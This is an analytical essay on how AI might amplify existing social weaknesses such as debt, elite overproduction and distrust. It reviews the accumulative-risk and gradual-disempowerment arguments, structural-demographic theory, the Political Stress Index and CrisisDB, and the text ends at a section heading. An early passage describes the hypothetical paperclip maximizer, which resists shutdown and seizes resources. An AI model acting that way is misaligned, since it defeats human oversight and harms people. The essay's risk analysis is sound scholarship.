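# Advanced AI as an Amplifier of Existing Weaknesses in Society

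## What it means for AI to amplify existing weaknesses

Most research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns disasters that AI would cause directly, such as a system escaping human control or someone using one to build a weapon. A smaller body of work examines how AI could contribute to catastrophe indirectly, by adding to weaknesses that societies already have. These include graduates who cannot find the careers they trained for, governments that owe more than they can easily repay, rival states that are arming against each other, and citizens who distrust the officials who would have to lead them through an emergency. AI could worsen any of these problems, or it could disrupt a society that they have already made fragile. Either way, the resulting breakdown would have more than one cause, and removing one of them might have been enough to prevent it.

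Work on this path draws on the history of revolutions and collapsed states, and on systems analysis, which traces how a failure in one part of a network spreads to others. It also needs some arithmetic from epidemiology, where researchers often have to test whether two causes do more harm together than they do separately.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent system whose only goal, making paperclips, sounds harmless. The system would resist shutdown, because it couldn't make paperclips while off, and it would seize factories, energy and computers to make more. Each gain would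 make the next one easier and human intervention harder, and people would die as a side effect.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, risk comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse with no recovery. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. The disruptions start in many ordinary AI systems rather than in one superintelligence, and they spread through particular clusters of institutions rather than everywhere at once.

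She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. The world gets by until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communication networks become large ones. Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts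 grow into wars.

The figures are assumptions, and the scenario is not a forecast. Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would recognize that disruptions had become critical, or how to calculate the combined effect of small risks. She does answer the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local problem can become a global one. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread quickly, but a weaker reason to think it could be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

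For the indirect path, though, the scenario has a more important limitation, because AI causes almost everything in it. AI destroys the jobs, degrades public debate, and then cuts the power, while the society's older problems play little part. Researchers can study centuries of indebted states and frustrated graduates to learn whether debt or blocked careers make societies fragile, but they have no such record for a world full of AI agents.

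### Gradual disempowerment

Another danger does not depend on a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people to run. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things that people want. Labor has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reason to educate these people and avoid angering them.

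If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and people are no longer needed. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue rather than taxes, are a partial precedent, and they tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one system would make up for problems in another. For example, if the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

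In the milder version of the outcome, called relative disempowerment, the economy grows, crime falls and elections go on. Politicians still pass laws, but AI systems advise them on which ones to pass, draft the text and do most of the work of implementing them, and voters have very little influence over the process. In the extreme version, called absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy even though the economy is rich on paper.

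A country could go through the milder version, permanent disempowerment, without a day of crisis. Measures of instability would miss it, and some might even improve. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse as separate endpoints that each need their own argument. Evidence about individuals does not settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, distinguishes the disempowerment that can occur in particular interactions from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

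Citizens' loss of influence can still lead to a revolt. A government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to relieve their hardship, and they may revolt if that hardship continues. A theory of crises can help explain the revolt, but it can't explain how people lose their influence in a society that stays calm.

### Shocks, pressures, triggers and collapse

A shock is a sudden disturbance, such as an epidemic, a lost war or a fast-spreading technology. Structural pressure is strain that builds over years or decades and makes a crisis more likely. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis in a society already under pressure. In the 2008 financial crisis, years of reckless mortgage lending and thin bank reserves were the structural pressure, and the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger.

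Shocks and triggers overlap but are not the same. An epidemic is a shock even if the society it hits stays stable. A trigger can be as small as one arrest or one rise in the price of bread, if enough people are already angry.

Collapse means the rapid and lasting loss of a society's central institutions. It is much more severe than a crisis, which societies often survive. The events of 2008 were a crisis but not a collapse, because governments and central banks rescued most of the large banks. Kasirzadeh is concerned with a still more severe outcome, a collapse from which nobody ever recovers. Whether an amplified crisis could go that far is a separate question from whether AI makes crises more likely.

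The Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research center that studies how global crises interact, similarly distinguishes between stresses, triggers and crises. Its analysts think triggers occur at largely random times and places, while stresses build slowly enough to track and model. If they are right, trying to guess which AI incident will set off a crisis is mostly wasted effort, and it is better to study the stresses. Identifying triggers in hindsight can also mislead, because someone can always find an event that came just before a crisis.

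### The amplifier claim in numbers

The amplifier claim is that AI does its most serious social harm by combining with existing weaknesses, so that their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. "Combining" is vague without numbers, so here is an invented example. Suppose a calm society and a strained one each face some chance of a crisis in the next ten years, and a shock may or may not hit them.

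| Chance of a crisis (invented figures) | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Calm society | 2% | 4% |
| Strained society | 10% | 30% |

In the calm society, the shock adds two percentage points to the risk. If it added the same amount in the strained society, the risk there would rise from 10% to 12%. This 12% is "the sum of the separate effects": a base of 2%, plus eight points for the strain and two for the shock.

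But one could also say that the shock doubles the calm society's risk. Doubling the strained society's 10% risk gives 20%, without any further interaction between strain and shock. The invented figure of 30% is higher than both the additive and multiplicative predictions, so it counts as amplification either way.

The choice of scale can reverse the answer. Suppose the strained society's risk had gone up to only 15%. Someone counting percentage points would report amplification, since 15% is more than 12%. Someone comparing ratios would report the opposite, since the shock raised the risk by half in the strained society and doubled it in the calm one. Both calculations would be correct. Epidemiologists know this problem well. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide to such methods, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will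 vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. Finding some interaction on a scale chosen afterwards is therefore unsurprising.

Taken literally, the amplifier claim requires only a result above 12%, the additive threshold. The additive scale is also more useful for prevention. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* makes this point for medicine, where the scale helps show where a limited supply of treatment would do the most good. With the invented figures, shielding 100 strained societies from the shock would prevent about 20 crises, compared with about two for 100 calm ones. A result above 20% is stronger evidence because it counts as amplification on either scale.

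Real data will rarely be this clean. Suppose 50 strained societies all suffer the shock. Multiplying predicts 10 crises, and the amplified rate of 30% predicts 15. But if the true risk were 20%, chance alone would still produce 15 or more crises about 6% of the time. Historians rarely have as many as 50 comparable cases, and AI is reaching nearly every country at once, which leaves few unaffected countries for comparison. The Political Stress Index can't supply the missing evidence. It multiplies measures of popular, elite and state pressure, which assumes that these pressures interact, so a high score is not evidence that they do.

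### Three ways AI could act

Even a clear result would not show the mechanism behind it. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines for observational studies in medicine, warns that whether the effects of two factors add or multiply does not point to a particular biological mechanism. The same caution applies to societies, where AI might be acting in at least three ways.

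AI might add to the pressure on a society by removing the junior jobs through which graduates enter a profession, or by weakening the tax base of a government already in debt. Either change would move the society from the calm row of the table toward the strained one. Moving all the way raises the risk by eight percentage points in a quiet decade, from 2% to 10%, and by 26 points in a decade with a shock, from 4% to 30%. AI can therefore make a society more vulnerable to an epidemic or a war without being the shock itself. This kind of harm is slow, and it should appear in statistics on jobs, wages and debt before any crisis occurs.

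AI might also trigger a crisis, as the cyberattack on the power grids does in the perfect storm scenario. A crash in the price of AI companies or a convincing fake recording of a head of state could do the same. Such an event could cause a crisis even if the society's underlying condition had not changed. There is little evidence for this effect because there is no data on triggers that have not happened yet.

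Finally, AI might weaken the response to a crisis. A government handling an emergency needs working communications, allies willing to help, and a public that believes its instructions. In the scenario, distrust does the most damage after the lights go out, when it keeps people from restoring order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related danger, that unaddressed brittleness in one domain can create or worsen vulnerabilities in others. The invented table omits the harm from a weaker response because it counts only how many crises begin, so it would miss a society that has no more crises than before but loses more in each one.

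### Four questions for each weakness

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe does not support the whole path. An argument that AI will amplify some weakness has several steps, and each can fail separately.

A claim that AI will amplify a weakness needs evidence that the weakness exists now. A general impression that governments are broke or that young people are desperate is not enough. The evidence will often differ between countries, and an average may not show the few where the danger is real.

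When judging whether a weakness raised the risk of crisis in the past, cases without a crisis matter as much as cases with one. Finding that every state that had a revolution was deep in debt proves little if the states that avoided revolution were just as indebted.

Many of these weaknesses were growing long before chatbots existed, so a worsening trend does not by itself show that AI has amplified them. Better evidence would be a change that begins when occupations, firms or countries adopt AI and is larger in those that use it most. A measured change is also stronger evidence than a forecast of one.

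Human responses can offset this amplification, since people who notice a danger usually do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the accumulative and gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes things worse. AI can also offset the amplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists faster development of medical countermeasures and better public administration among the ways AI could make societies more resilient. It also gives an example directly relevant to the perfect storm. In 2025, Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting one.

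## A theory of how societies build up to a crisis

Structural-demographic theory (SDT) tries to explain how several weaknesses together make a society prone to crisis. It holds that instability grows from hardship among ordinary people, competition among elites, and a weakened state. Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, developed the theory in the 1980s to explain revolutions in farming societies. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to studying history, later adapted it to industrial societies and used it to forecast a decade of unrest in the United States and Western Europe.

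### Population growth and the English Revolution

In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls finding the idea partly by accident. In 1978 he was a graduate student looking for a force that could set rulers, elites, peasants and townspeople against each other at the same time, and in many countries within the same decades. After a teaching job fell through, he took the only one left, in a course on the American family. There he learned how the baby boom had strained everything from the job market to the federal budget, and he wondered what larger and longer population growth had done to economies that depended on farmland.

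He found that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion he looked at between 1500 and 1900. He also found that populations barely grew in Europe, China and the Ottoman Empire from about 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, when those regions had no major revolts. Comparing periods with and without revolts is more informative than looking only at revolutions, but his comparison covers only a few long periods, in regions that suffered some of the same bad weather and disease.

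His first detailed case was the English Revolution of 1640. A growing population raised food prices and rents and lowered real wages, and people without land moved to the towns. The Crown's traditional taxes failed to keep up with inflation, so the king tried to get more out of landowners, through Parliament or by going around it. High rents and busy towns had also made new families rich enough to seek offices and honors, but there were too few of these to go around. Historians had been puzzled that the two sides in the civil war, which sometimes included members of the same family, did not divide neatly by class, region or religion, and this competition helps to explain why.

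Goldstone combined measures of the three pressures into the Political Stress Index (PSI). The index was low before the 17th century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, and then declined. His 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, extended the argument to France, the Ottoman Empire and China. It won the American Sociological Association's top book award, but most historians rejected it as too sweeping.

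### The five stages of a crisis

*Crises Averted* (2025), by Hoyer, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, divides the typical course of events into five stages. In the first stage, a society is growing. The state has enough money, its officials mostly follow the rules, and the gap between the elite and everyone else is fairly narrow.

In the second stage, growth slows but the population keeps rising. More workers compete for jobs, wages fall behind, and living standards drop for much of the population, a decline known as popular immiseration. Employers and landowners profit greatly from cheap labor, and later historians may call the period a golden age because of its palaces and paintings.

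Wealth at the top then enlarges the elite, which brings on the third stage, elite overproduction, in which more people seek elite positions than there are positions to fill. Rich families want to use their money to gain high office, and educated people from below hope to join them, but the number of senators or chief executives hardly changes. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, calls those who fail and become radicals "counter-elites". They are dangerous because they have the education and connections to organize other people who are angry.

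In the fourth stage, the elites who prospered earlier have secured low taxes and hereditary privileges, and the state runs short of money (state fiscal distress). The government can no longer afford to relieve poverty or contain violence, and people start to see it as useless or corrupt, which weakens it further. By the fifth stage, an assassination, a riot or a famine can set off major unrest. Eventually the pressures ease or a new state forms, and the cycle starts again.

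Hoyer and colleagues describe this sequence as an idealized type, and real cases depart from it. For example, the United States before the Civil War is one of the theory's best-known cases, but it lacks one of the three pressures. Turchin's model treats the state component as a constant because the federal government had no fiscal crisis. The theory also does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be, and past outcomes have ranged from a palace coup to complete collapse.

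According to SDT, conflict within the elite is the main driver among the three pressures. In this theory, raising living standards does not end a period of instability until elite overproduction has also reversed.

### The Political Stress Index

The modern version of the index, which Turchin set out in 2013, multiplies measures of the three pressures:

PSI = (1/w) × U × Y × (e/ε) × D × (1 − T)

The first three terms concern the general population. The relative wage, w, is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. U is the share of people who live in cities, where crowds gather more easily. Y is the share aged 20 to 29, who are the easiest to radicalize and suffer most when too many people enter the job market at once.

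Turchin introduced the use of relative wages, as Goldstone (2023) explains in *A review essay on End Times*. Goldstone had used real wages, which measure what workers can buy. The change greatly affects what counts as hardship. If pay rises by 1% a year after inflation while output per person rises by 2%, workers can buy more every year, but their relative wage falls and the PSI rises.

The elite terms are e, the elite's share of the population, and ε, the average elite income divided by GDP per person. The ratio e/ε rises when elites become a larger share of the population or when their average income falls relative to GDP per person. The state terms are D, government debt divided by GDP, and T, the share of people who trust the government, so 1 − T is the share who do not. For the United States, Turchin counts people as distrustful if they tell the Pew Research Center that they trust Washington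 only "some of the time" or "never". His series begins in 1958, as do Pew's data on this question.

Here is an invented example, in which a country's situation worsens moderately in almost every respect.

| Term | Invented change | PSI multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (w) | Falls 5% | 1.053 |
| Urban share (U) | None | 1.000 |
| Share aged 20 to 29 (Y) | None | 1.000 |
| Elite numbers (e) | Rise 10% | 1.100 |
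| Elite income (ε) | Falls 10% | 1.111 |
| Debt relative to GDP (D) | Rises 10% | 1.100 |
| Distrust (1 − T) | Rises from 75% to 80% | 1.067 |
| All together | | 1.51 |

Each change alone raises the PSI by not much more than 11%, but together they raise it by about 51%. The PSI is useful only for comparing a society with its own past. There is no agreed way to convert it into a probability, so this rise does not mean that a crisis has become 51% more likely.

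If the five separate effects were added instead, the total would be about 43%. The other eight percentage points come from multiplying them. Turchin states that multiplication is an assumption. It gives every term equal weight, so a 10% rise in debt counts as much as a 10% rise in the number of elites. It also means that a given pressure has a larger effect in a society that is already strained. A 10% rise in debt adds 10 points to a PSI of 100, but 30 points to a PSI of 300.

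Amplification is built into the PSI formula, so a rising PSI can't be evidence for the amplifier claim. A test of the claim would compare a model that adds the pressures with one that multiplies them, to see which better predicts crises across a large set of societies.

There is a further problem with the elite terms, which is that Turchin usually calculates them instead of measuring them. His equation for elite numbers is:

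rate of change of e = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

Here w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets how fast people move. When relative wages fall below w₀, employers keep more of what the economy produces, more people get rich, and the elite grows. Elite income then follows from a second equation:

ε = (1 − λw)/e

The numerator is the part of the economy left after paying workers, where λ is the employed share of the population, about half. The elites divide this surplus among themselves.

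Both elite terms thus come from the relative wage, so the PSI's seven symbols represent fewer than seven independent facts. The size of the elite also counts twice, because a larger elite raises e and lowers ε. If relative wages stay the same and the elite grows by 10%, its average income falls by 9% and the elite part of the index rises by 21%.

### The 2010 forecast and its assessment

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists to forecast the coming decade. Turchin has written that he already had a working model by then, and that its results for the United States scared him. His short letter predicted "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe". He pointed to stagnating or falling real wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, too many young people with advanced degrees, and exploding public debt. He published the details of the model only later,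 so readers in 2010 could wait to see whether the prediction came true but could not check the calculation behind it.

The forecast was bold because unrest in the major Western countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and extending that trend would have led to the opposite forecast.

Ten years later, Turchin assessed his own forecast with the sociologist Andrey Korotayev in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020). They used an archive of yearly data on more than 200 countries to count anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). They left out revolutions and purges, which are too rare in mature democracies to show a trend. The counts cover the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain from 1946 to 2018.

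In the United States, demonstrations and riots became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. The United Kingdom followed the same pattern, and the other three countries also saw sharp increases. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the prediction was accurate. They expected the turbulence to last, because past periods of this kind had a median length of 10 to 15 years.

Turchin was testing his own prediction, but this is less of a concern because he had published it beforehand, the counts came from an outside archive, and he and Korotayev published their data and code. They also compared the archive's American riot counts with a separate database and found similar broad trends. But that comparison stopped in 2010, so it can't rule out that some of the later jump came from changes in how newspapers reported protests or how the archive recorded them.

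A bigger question is how much the theory contributed to the forecast's success. Turchin and Korotayev mention a second, shorter cycle in American history, in which violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, with the next peak due around 2020. This cycle is not part of SDT, and someone who knew only those three dates could have made much the same forecast by adding 50 years to the last one. In early 2010 the world was just coming out of its worst financial crisis in decades, which gave people another reason to expect protests.

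The other four countries add less support than four independent cases would. In 2020 only the United States and the United Kingdom had full models, and *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017) presented the British one when most of the decade had passed. Nobody had calculated a PSI for France, Italy or Spain that events could have proved wrong. Because Western countries share markets, media and protest movements, a rise in all five may also be closer to one event than to five. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge this difficulty in general terms.

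The events they counted also differ from what Goldstone set out to explain, which was how governments lose control of their countries. In the United States, riots outnumbered peaceful demonstrations in the 1960s, but after 2010 there were five times as many peaceful demonstrations as riots. Frequent peaceful marches may mean that people are angry, but they may also mean that people expect marching to work. Turchin and Korotayev showed that a forecast of more unrest came true, which counts in the theory's favor, but they did not show that the PSI can be used to distinguish a decade of protest from the approach of a civil war.

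### Tests that measure elites directly

The most serious challenge to the modern version of SDT came from *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023), by an economist at the European Central Bank. Georgescu took the American data that Turchin and Korotayev had published and replaced their calculated figures for elites with measured ones. He measured elite numbers as the share of households with incomes above $150,000 in 2020 dollars, and elite income as the share of national income that went to the top fifth of households.

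Calculated elite income peaks around 1987 and then falls steeply, as the theory requires if too many elites are sharing the surplus, but measured elite income rises steadily. In the formula, the rising incomes outweigh the growing number of elites, so the PSI stays flat throughout, while Turchin and Korotayev's version climbs steeply after 2010. Georgescu also tried law students and the pay of law graduates as measures of the elite. That version starts only in 2006 and is also mostly flat, with a peak in 2010.

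Georgescu's measures also have weaknesses. The top fifth of households can't grow as a proportion of all households, so its share of income can't show what happens when an elite becomes overcrowded. Counting households above $150,000 captures people who have succeeded, while the theory is mainly about those who have not. A 28-year-old with a doctorate and a temporary job would appear in neither measure. The flat line therefore doesn't rule out elite overproduction, but it does show that the steep rise in the PSI depends on how Turchin calculates elites, since the rise disappears under a reasonable alternative.

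A test on Poland supports the same conclusion. In *Political Stress Index of Poland*, Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) could measure elites directly for recent decades because Polish statistics report pay by occupation. They counted managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and a tenth of several other professions. Turchin's equations gave quite different numbers. When they ran the equations from 1950, the elite grew to an absurd 93% of the population by the 1990s. They also found the results very sensitive to the parameter μ₀, which Turchin set at 0.002 in his model of the 19th century and 0.1 for the 20th, with little explanation.

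Yet the same flawed calculation produced a PSI that rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked just as Polish communism fell. Stachowiak and Pasek suspect that it had measured something real that was given the wrong name. They suggest reading e as resentment over low pay that builds up over years, because e depends only on wages and includes the effects of past wages. Under this reading, people can become rebellious without any surplus of would-be elites.

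The Polish index for recent years shows no sign of a coming revolt, whether elites are measured or calculated. With measured elites, it even declined slightly after 2010, while Polish politics became more polarized and large crowds marched against abortion restrictions. Stachowiak and Pasek take this to mean that the index fails to capture conflicts over values. They also point to a large group of Poles who reached their twenties around 2006. According to the theory, such a group adds to the danger, but Poland had recently joined the European Union, and many of them moved abroad.

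### What drives relative wages

Georgescu's other main criticism concerns the start of the causal chain. In Turchin's account of the United States, wages stopped keeping up with the economy in the 1970s largely because the supply of workers grew faster than demand, as baby boomers and then immigrants entered the labor force. Georgescu drew on estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared wages across 500 demographic groups between 1980 and 2016. In those estimates, automation accounted for about 63% of the variance in wages and labor supply for only about 11%.

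These percentages show why some groups did better than others. They would not reflect an oversupply of workers that held down everyone's pay equally, so they don't fully rule out Turchin's explanation. Automation also explains around half of the fall in labor's share of American income over the same period. That estimate is closer to what the PSI measures, since Georgescu treats labor's share as roughly equivalent to the relative wage.

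If Georgescu is right, the theory is wrong about modern America in two ways. Machines and foreign competition held down relative wages more than an excess of workers did, and the elites who gained from this became richer instead of crowding each other out. The disagreement matters for education policy. In 2010 Turchin warned against producing more graduates than the economy could absorb, while Georgescu recommends wider access to education because demand for skilled workers had outrun supply for most of the period since 1850.

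Georgescu also found that four of the PSI's ingredients (the relative wage, government debt, the share of people in their twenties and distrust of the government) together explained only about 18% of the variance in American demonstrations. Georgescu had to leave out the calculated elite terms because they were almost perfectly correlated with the relative wage. The 18% figure is consistent with a real influence but too low for reliable forecasting.

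Neither Turchin nor Goldstone appears to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is a passage Turchin wrote ten years earlier, which notes that average elite income can fall while top incomes keep rising, because a few winners take more and more while the rest fall behind. This is a good reason not to judge elites as a whole by their millionaires. It does not fully answer Georgescu, whose measure covers the whole top fifth, but many people within that fifth or just below it could still be losing out.

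Goldstone's review of Turchin's book *End Times* appeared shortly after Georgescu's article and does not address it. Goldstone says the PSI explains dozens of past rebellions and revolutions better than any alternative, but admits to "a rather strong vested interest" in the success of Turchin's analysis. In October 2025 Turchin began to update his American data, which had ended in 2015. In *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, Turchin (2025) says that each pressure should ideally have several measures, and that an earlier book of his used about 40 in all. Checking the calculated number of elites against that many measures would partly answer Georgescu's objection.

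### How technology enters the index

Turchin and Georgescu are closer on technology than Georgescu's criticism suggests. Turchin's wage model includes demand for workers as well as supply, and he estimates demand by dividing total output by output per hour of work. Anything that raises output per hour without raising total output therefore reduces the demand for labor. Turchin found that American labor demand stopped growing around 2000 and attributed this to slow economic growth combined with rapid productivity gains.

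Turchin's estimates, based on American data from 1927 to 2012, allow a rough calculation of a new technology's effect. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 10%, while the population, labor force and minimum wage stay the same. If firms use the gain only to cut staff, total output is unchanged and demand for labor falls by 9%. In his model, real wages fall by about 15% after five years. The relative wage falls by the same proportion, which raises the PSI by 17% with the elite terms and everything else unchanged.

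Now suppose that firms sell 10% more instead, and nobody loses a job. Real wages rise by about 6%. Because output grows faster, relative wages still fall by almost 4%, and the PSI rises by about the same proportion. But if the amount owed stays the same, debt relative to GDP falls by 9%, which more than cancels the effect of wages on the index. The elites also become richer, which lowers the index further until their numbers catch up.

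So the same gain in productivity can raise or lower the PSI, depending on whether it replaces workers or expands the economy. If Georgescu is right that automation has mattered more than labor supply, the replacement of workers deserves more attention than work on SDT has usually given it, although Turchin has since made his own argument about AI and graduates. However, the calculation covers only the PSI, not whether a higher PSI leads to actual unrest. Georgescu's 18% casts more doubt on that link than on any other part of the theory, at least for a modern democracy.

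## What databases of past crises and fallen states show

The 18% figure describes one country over a few decades. To learn how often strained societies fall into crisis, and what happens when they do, researchers need to compare many societies, including little-known ones. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that earlier writers relied on a few famous cases, such as the fall of the Roman Empire. Such cases are often famous because they ended badly, so they can make crises in general look more destructive than they are.

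CrisisDB describes 168 historical crises, and the Mortality of States database (MOROS) records when hundreds of states began and ended. Neither was built to test the amplifier claim, but each is relevant to parts of it.

### How researchers built Seshat and CrisisDB

CrisisDB is an extension of Seshat, a databank that stores information on past societies in a standard form so that researchers can compare them. Seshat began with 30 areas in ten world regions, including Cuzco in Peru and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, and has since expanded, according to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026). Research assistants and editors read the scholarly literature, consult historians and archaeologists, and summarize what they learn in short entries. An entry might record that a kingdom split in two and cite the sources, without the explanation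 of why it split that a historian might write a chapter on.

For CrisisDB, the team defined a crisis as "a period of high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction". In practice, this means a time when unrest or institutional failure seemed to be increasing compared with roughly the previous 50 years. The definition covers near misses as well as disasters, so the database includes Japan's Meiji Restoration along with the French Revolution. The team collected 250 candidates from specialists and the literature, then dropped 82 that had too little reliable information, leaving 168. These occurred in societies ranging from city-states to empires, between the Bronze Age and the early 20th century. The omitted cases are unlikely to be a random selection, since small and ancient societies usually leave the poorest records.

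In Seshat's public records, *Crisis Consequences*, each crisis has entries for 21 possible consequences. Fifteen describe the disruption, such as an epidemic, a civil war, a conquest or the assassination of a ruler. The other six are reforms, such as a new constitution or wider voting rights. Coders mark each one as present, absent, inferred to be present or absent, or unknown, and write a short account with references.

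The last years of China's Western Han dynasty are a well-documented example. The regent Wang Mang demoted members of the imperial family to commoners and had the young emperor poisoned, and several uprisings against him failed. The coders recorded an uprising, an assassination and downward mobility among the elite, and marked the other 12 disruptions as absent.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) measures the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 such outcomes occurred. The Western Han case would score three. Each outcome has equal weight, so the assassination of a ruler adds one point, the same as the loss of a large part of the population.

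### What happened in the 168 crises

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarizes the results from a draft that Hoyer's team released that year. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but durations ranged from less than a year to more than two centuries. About half of the crises involved some kind of civil war. Around 5%, or eight or nine cases, ended in some form of collapse.

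The team's policy brief sounds grimmer. Hoyer and colleagues write that the vast majority of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or even complete collapse. The two descriptions are compatible because the brief lists complete collapse, which nearly all societies in the sample avoided, alongside more common outcomes. But a reader could easily conclude from the brief that societies in crisis usually collapse.

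The 5% figure is also less certain than it looks. Seshat's records list a collapse, either documented or inferred, at Cahokia near present-day St. Louis, at Tiwanaku in the Andes, among the Hohokam of Arizona and among the Classic Maya. These four cases would make up about half of the collapses in the sample, and scholars know them largely from archaeology. For the Hohokam, the coders marked 17 of the 21 consequences as unknown. For Tiwanaku, they noted that people moved away to better farmland rather than dying out. If experts reclassified a few of these cases, the share of crises that ended in collapse would change noticeably.

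Most crises led to no reforms, and severe crises led to no more reforms than mild ones. This counts against the popular idea that a society has to suffer a great disaster before it will change. Revolutions made a bigger difference than severity. FJehn reports that reforms followed in 65% of the cases with a revolution and 23% of those without one.

The measures of revolution and reform partly overlap, so this gap shouldn't be read as the effect of revolutions on reform. The team defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government by mass mobilization "to create new political institutions", and it counts a new constitution as a reform. Missing information could widen the gap further. Coders often can't tell whether a society known only from its ruins had a revolution or a reform. If an analyst counts both unknowns as "no", the case is recorded as a crisis with no revolution and no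 reform, although it may have had either or both.

FJehn also reports that crises have not become milder over time, and that those of the last thousand years were somewhat more severe than earlier ones. Gaps in the records could bias this comparison in either direction. Minor crises in the distant past may have gone unrecorded, which would make ancient crises look worse on average. But recent crises have fuller records, so coders can find more of the 15 outcomes and score those crises as more severe.

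### Similar causes and different outcomes

Hoyer and colleagues mainly conclude that there is no typical crisis. The outcomes were uncorrelated, so knowing that a crisis involved a civil war, for example, tells you little about whether it also involved an epidemic or a conquest. The draft by Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) also checked whether a society's territory, religion, administrative size or place in time could predict what would happen to it, and mostly they could not.

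The individual records show this variety. In the early eighth century, a dispute within the royal family split the kingdom of Chenla, in what is now Cambodia, but the coders found no civil war, epidemic or fall in population. The Western Han crisis had uprisings and a poisoned emperor, but the empire did not split. The Classic Maya lost population, abandoned major centers and broke up into smaller states over about a century.

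Hoyer's team nevertheless thinks crises build up in much the same way, through the three pressures of structural-demographic theory. In the 2026 brief, they call the process behind this the "wealth pump", because people at the top use their wealth to change the rules in their own favor and so become even richer. According to an article on the website Resilience, the team compares the overall pattern to a ginkgo leaf. The stem represents the fairly similar path that societies take into a crisis, and the fan represents the many ways they can leave it.

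The evidence that outcomes vary is much better than the evidence for a common path into crisis. The variety shows up in a count of 168 cases, while the common path rests mainly on detailed histories of particular societies, several of which the team chose because they illustrated it. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, argue that slowly building pressures largely determine how badly a drought or an epidemic disrupts a society. They call this relationship well documented but say that work to measure its strength is still under way.

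This leaves a gap in the finding that outcomes are unpredictable. The theory says that three pressures matter, not territory or religion, and the draft lists none of those pressures among its predictors. A society with a very high Political Stress Index may still tend to have a worse crisis than one with a moderately high index. With so many unknowns, there are bound to be some coding errors, which would also weaken any correlation.

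A related theory, Turchin's secular cycles, fit the data poorly. It holds that farming societies rise and fall over two to three centuries, and FJehn reasons that states should therefore tend to end in a major crisis. In CrisisDB, some states lasted long after severe crises, while others ended after minor ones. Crises in the second half of a state's life were only slightly more severe than those in the first half.

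These results matter mainly because they limit what we can forecast about the indirect path from AI to catastrophe. If AI pushed an already strained country into a crisis, no one could confidently predict from CrisisDB whether it would end in civil war, a change of ruler or a successful reform.

### The ages at which states end

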